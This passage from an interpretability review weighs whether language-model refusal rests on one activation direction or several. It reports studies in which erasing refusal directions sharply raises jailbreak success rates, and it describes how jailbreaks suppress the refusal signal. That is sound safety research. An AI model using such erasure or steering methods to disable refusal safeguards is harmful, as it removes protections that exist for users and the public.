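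These results fit a version of the single-direction account in which many features feed into one direction that largely determines whether the model refuses. That dominant direction would then predict refusals without explaining them. The number and meaning of the smaller components may depend on the training data, which contained several known families of jailbreaks. The method finds only what fine-tuning changed, so it would miss any refusal features the model already had.

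### Is refusal a line or a curved region?

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, argue that refusal occupies a curved region, or manifold, of the hidden states rather than a single line. They placed 16 reference points across the hidden states of 4,000 harmful prompts and subtracted the average hidden state of harmless prompts from each. This gave 16 directions that overlapped but were not identical.

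In all eight models, erasing several of these directions weakened refusal more than erasing only the difference in means. In Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 88.1% with several directions erased and 15.1% with only the difference in means erased. But the researchers had searched for the most effective combination of directions, while the single direction was just a difference in means. They also made a fairer comparison, using single directions found with the method of Wollschläger and colleagues.

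| Model | Difference in means erased | One optimised direction erased | Several directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9 | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.1 | 89.3 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1 | 32.1 | 88.1 |

The figures are attack success rates in per cent. In Gemma, a better single direction closed most of the gap, so the difference in means was a poor choice of direction. In Llama, the optimised direction still fell far short of the combination, which is harder to explain with a single direction.

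Piras and colleagues' directions are also harmful-request directions, because they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They may differ because the prompts cover different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmful-request directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did.

None of this shows that the region is curved, because sixteen points can spread over a round cloud as easily as over a curved sheet. Piras and colleagues cite a clear case of nonlinear structure from earlier work, which found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Different days on a circle can have the same projection whichever direction a researcher chooses, so no single projection can identify every day. None of the experiments described here has found a comparable shape for refusal.

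The later layers could also respond nonlinearly to features that do lie along straight lines. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is the product of two numbers, one for how dangerous the subject is and one for how practical the requested help is. Raising the first number by 1 would raise the product by 1 for a request at (3, 1), but by 3 for a request at (1, 3). Steering by a fixed amount would then affect some prompts much more than others. The irregular effects of steering strength in the image-tool study and in Qwen3-VL-4B fit this idea, but damage to the model's processing could also produce them.

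### Harmfulness and refusal in text models

The variables researchers most often conflate are whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmful-request direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the final formatting marker. Adding either direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 8B refuse, at rates of up to 94% for the harmful-request direction and 100% for the refusal direction, so the two look interchangeable on this test alone.

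To separate perceived harm from the tendency to refuse, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmless request should get a "No", which resembles a refusal. A direction that makes the request seem more harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only pushes the model toward refusing should leave it at "No".

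In Qwen2 7B, adding the harmful-request direction to harmless requests changed answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the harmful-request direction from harmful requests changed answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The researchers report similar results in other models and with other wordings.

This steering experiment is more convincing than a comparison of angles. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2 7B, but they came from different tokens, which may explain some of the difference. In the steering experiment, the researchers added both directions to the same tokens and got opposite effects. The refusal direction might still partly represent the word "No" rather than a decision to decline. Zhao and colleagues describe it as encoding mainly surface-level refusal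 signals.

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal also helps to explain jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreaks tested lowered the refusal signal while the model's states still resembled those for harmful requests. Some persuasive rewordings lowered the refusal signal and also made the states resemble those for harmless requests. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal.

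These findings are compatible with the single-direction account, since harmfulness may be one of several inputs to a later refusal direction, as in the pattern that Pan and colleagues found. But the experiment rules out using one direction to represent both harm and refusal. This matters for the response-safety direction in the image-tool study, which could combine the two.

### Detection without control, and control that varies

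Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found directions in VLMs that almost perfectly detect harm arising only from an image and text together, but these directions do not control refusal. Good detection also did not guarantee control in the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B.

Even when steering works on average, it may fail on particular inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits, opinions and similar behaviours. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths and measured how quickly the model's preference for the intended answer rose with strength. In several sets, steering shifted the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions.

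Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "A" and others when it was "B", even though the researchers had balanced the two letters in the data used to build the vectors.

Multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to refusals of harmful requests, but later work helps to explain when steering is reliable. A steering vector is the average of the differences between paired examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the vector with those individual differences. Steering worked better when the differences pointed the same way and when the two groups of states were well separated. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest checking whether the differences point the same way. If they point in many directions, their average may describe few of the individual cases.

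### What a single direction gets right

The best evidence for a common direction comes from a paper by Joad and colleagues that set out to show there are several. The 11 directions they tested had much the same effect on how often a model refused, even though the directions came from cases as different as harmful requests, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused. For example, one produced moral objections and another produced confusion about the question.

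The similar effect on refusal rates calls for some caution. At the main strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests whichever direction the researchers used, so the rates had little room to differ. The researchers did find a similar trade-off at lower strengths.

Their erasure results vary more. The table shows the percentage of previously refused requests that each model stopped refusing. The mixed direction comes from prompts drawn from all 11 sets.

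| Model | Individual directions, lowest to highest | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9 to 73.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1 to 39.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 to 14.1 | 81.1 |

One explanation is that each direction contains a shared part and a part specific to its category. If the two parts are equally long and at right angles, and the specific parts are unrelated to each other, any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Each direction has a similarity of 0.71 with the shared part, but the average of all 11 directions has 0.96 because the specific parts largely cancel out. A mixed direction would then work much better than an individual one.

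The similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 are weak evidence for this explanation by themselves, because Joad and colleagues subtracted the same harmless average for ten of the 11 directions. If the harmless average and two category averages are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if the categories share nothing to do with refusal. The erasure results are better evidence, but they are not entirely clear. According to the paper's text, erasing the main safety direction made refusals collapse on several safety sets, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of only 1.8% for that direction in Gemma.

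*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses better-matched prompts and supports the idea of a shared part. It compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to harm, while controlling for prompt content and model training. The two kinds of refusal shared a dominant direction, but directions from safety refusals transferred to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. The researchers conclude that both kinds involve a common commitment to refuse, which then takes a form specific to the reason.

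There is also a mathematical reason to expect one useful direction near the end of a model. The model's final score for each word is a dot product between the rescaled hidden state h and that word's row w of the unembedding matrix, so the difference between the scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" is

w(Sorry) · h − w(Sure) · h = [w(Sorry) − w(Sure)] · h.

The choice between these two words depends on one direction, however many features in earlier layers contribute to it. A late direction can therefore predict refusals and control how a reply begins even if the mechanism behind refusal has many dimensions. That may be enough for a monitor that only has to detect when the model is about to refuse.

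### What result would favour one direction?

The most informative test would extend the earlier patching tests to any pair of runs where a change, such as adding a jailbreak, affects whether the model refuses. A researcher would fix a candidate direction u using other categories of request. At a middle layer, one patch would transfer only the difference between the runs along u, as before, and another would transfer the rest of the difference. If the runs' refusal rates differ by 40 percentage points, the results might look like this.

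| Change from transferring u only | Change from transferring everything else | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 38 points | 2 points | one direction carries nearly all of the effect |
| 15 points | 25 points | u matters, but so do other components |
| 39 points | 38 points | either route is enough by itself |
| 3 points | 4 points | the effect needs both together |

Only the first result would clearly favour one direction over several. It would have to hold for kinds of harm that were not used to find u, and for both harmful and harmless requests. Researchers should also search as hard for the best single direction as for the best set, since the Gemma results show how much a poor choice can matter. If adding more directions to the best one brought no gain, the single-direction account would be much stronger.

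The direction would also have to work across conditions. In the image-tool study, the direction fitted after a tool call barely helped when the model answered directly, at least at the dose tested.
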